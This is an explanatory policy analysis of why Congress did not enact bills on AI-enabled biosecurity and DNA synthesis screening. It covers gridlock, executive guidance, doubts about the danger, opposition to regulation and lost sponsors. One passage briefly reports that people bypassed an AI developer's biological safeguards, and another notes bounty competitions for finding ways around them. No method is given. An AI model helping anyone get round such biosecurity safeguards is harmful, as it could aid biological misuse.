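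Divided jurisdiction makes it harder to write a single law on AI models, DNA orders and laboratories, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of the 2023 Senate bills. Markey and Budd both sat on the health committee that received their AI bills, and that committee approved the much larger S. 2333 within two days. The bill on screening standards also had to pass only one House committee, which approved it a day after its introduction in 2025. It then waited almost 15 months for a vote of the full House.

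General gridlock in Congress explains more of why these bills did not become law. Mehta and Hopkins write that Congress has recently enacted fewer bills than ever before. They count 18 federal actions on synthesis screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and see this as growing momentum. But their list consists mostly of reports, letters, guidance, orders and bills. The only enacted statute on the list is a 2022 California law on how state universities buy synthetic DNA.

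Party control may have mattered too. Mehta and Hopkins describe S. 3741 as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Two Democrats, Markey and Eshoo, had sponsored the 2023 mandate while Republicans controlled the House. That could explain why the House version failed, but not why the Senate version did, since Democrats controlled the Senate.

Gridlock also can't explain why the December 2024 agreement left out the AI and synthesis sections. Leaders of both parties had agreed on a package with hundreds of pages of health policy and room for much smaller matters. Someone must have either decided that those sections were not worth keeping or failed to get everyone to accept them.

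### Did executive action make the bills seem unnecessary?

The two sections were most likely dropped because the executive branch had already done much of what they required. The health department published a draft of its new screening guidance in April 2022, according to Epstein and colleagues, more than a year before Budd and Hickenlooper introduced S. 2356. It issued the final version in October 2023. By December 2024, an instruction to update the guidance within a year would have looked out of date.

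Much the same happened to the AI study in section 407. President Biden's October 2023 order led to a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, published in March 2025. If Congress had enacted section 407 at the end of 2023, the report it required from the Academies would not have been due until about February 2026. The studies would have differed in scope, since the Academies left out general chatbots and section 407 used large language models as its example. The order also did not require the health department to report to Congress on its response. But a negotiator looking for sections to cut could reasonably have thought one study was enough.

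This explanation fits the dates well, but it remains an inference without a statement from the negotiators. It also fits officials' long-standing preference for guidance over legislation. Epstein and colleagues describe how a government working group that first met in 2007 recommended voluntary screening guidance instead of legislation. Guidance was easier to revise as the science changed and did not require setting up a regulator.

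Funding conditions are a middle option between guidance and law. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds about 75% of life sciences research in the United States. If that is right, a president can use funding conditions to reach most researchers without Congress, and members may see less need for a statute to cover the rest.

Executive action is a weaker explanation for Congress's inaction after January 2025. Congress made none of these bills binding law in the 18 months between President Trump's order to replace the screening framework and the new policy of November 2026. Members who relied on the executive branch were also relying on unfinished work. Epstein and colleagues point out that NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced the screening specifications and tests that Biden's order assigned to them before its rescission.

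### Doubts about the danger and the cost

The evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely has been uncertain throughout this period. In a recent example given by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models, but it described these people as "working scientists" and did not say that they intended harm. A member of Congress could read this as a warning about weak safeguards or as a sign that the safeguards hinder ordinary research.

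Doubts about the risk from synthetic DNA are older. Epstein and colleagues recount that after the government issued its first screening guidance in 2010, skeptics argued that cheap DNA and online sequences did little to help novices, who would still lack practical laboratory knowledge. Even Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who supported the guidance, advised against stricter oversight at the time, though Gronvall later testified for a mandatory screening bill in Maryland.

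Doubts about the evidence may have hurt S. 2400 and S. 5616, since uncertainty is a sensible reason to hesitate over a mandate. They are a much worse reason to reject S. 2399 or section 407, whose purpose was to find out how serious the danger was. If these doubts had been the main obstacle, the studies should have been easier to pass than the mandates, but Congress enacted neither.

Members may also have worried about slowing American research while China catches up. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that excessive regulation could slow American biomedicine and AI, but that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. It still recommends compulsory screening for private orders, licensed auditors for the most advanced AI models, and federal licenses for sensitive laboratory equipment.

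Concern about China could therefore help some bills and hurt others. It helped the BIOSECURE Act, and supporters of synthesis screening also cite it. Industry resistance is probably not why the screening bills failed in Congress, since the leading suppliers want a federal mandate.

The evidence of industry resistance is better at state level. The Maryland bill, from February 2021, would have required DNA suppliers to obtain certification and fined those without it up to $1,000 a day. A representative of the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, testified against it, partly because the matter "requires federal regulation" rather than a patchwork of state laws, an argument that also supported action by Congress. Epstein and colleagues record that the sponsor withdrew the bill that April, before a floor vote. The testimony may have contributed, though the timing alone does not prove it.

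### Opposition to regulating AI

General resistance to AI regulation is most relevant to the two bills that would have put duties on AI developers. Congress had only two weeks to consider S. 5616, which largely explains why it failed. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 had much more time and sponsors from both parties, but no committee took it up. President Trump's decision not to replace the reporting duties in Biden's order suggests that his administration would not have pressed Congress for a bill with such duties.

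Developers' voluntary measures may have made delay easier to defend. The Congressional Research Service describes OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026, which covers biological risks among others, and competitions in which OpenAI pays people to find ways around its biological safeguards. The Belfer Center counters that such measures vary between companies and can weaken under competitive pressure. They also come from large companies whose main products are chatbots, so they do little about an open-source protein model from a university.

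Not all AI companies opposed legislation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Opposition to AI rules also can't explain why the synthesis bills didn't become law. Those bills imposed no duties on AI developers, and several AI companies' chief executives publicly supported them.

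### Did the bills lose their sponsors?

Three sponsors left Congress when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Eshoo and Romney retired, and Casey, the lead sponsor of S. 2333, had lost his seat. Their departures made their proposals harder to revive but did not cause the bills to fail, because the bills expired with that Congress.

Bills can also survive the loss of a sponsor. Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, led the first bill on screening standards, H.R. 9194, and lost her seat in November 2024. Salinas took over and introduced H.R. 3029 with McCormick, the original Republican sponsor, which became the most successful of the synthesis bills. By contrast, Markey and Budd stayed in the Senate and reintroduced their strategy bill as S. 501 in February 2025, but it has not advanced since.

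### The position in December 2026

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill still pending then will lapse. H.R. 3029 is closest to enactment. Before the President could sign it, the Senate would have to pass the House text unchanged, or both chambers would have to agree on another version. Even if it became law, suppliers would not have to follow the standards it produces.

A screening mandate is further from becoming law. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 are separate Senate and House bills, and NTI is already looking to the next Congress for a combined version. Sponsors would have to introduce that version as a new bill and start again with committee referral. Unlike earlier sponsors, they could start from the detailed system in the White House policy of November 2026 and extend it to private buyers. But members could also see that policy as a reason to wait.

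The Congressional Research Service says the 120th Congress could write the executive policies into law or keep deferring to the executive branch and oversee its work. It also cites a more modest proposal, S. 4363, as an example of how Congress could have the next national biodefense threat assessment examine engineering biology and the laws that govern it. S. 4363 would again produce an assessment without binding anyone outside government.

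State legislatures may put more pressure on Congress. Mehta and Hopkins list bills in New York and California that would require synthesis screening. If either state enacts one, suppliers that sell nationwide will have to follow it there, and could then ask for a uniform federal rule for the same reason the Maryland Tech Council gave in 2021.
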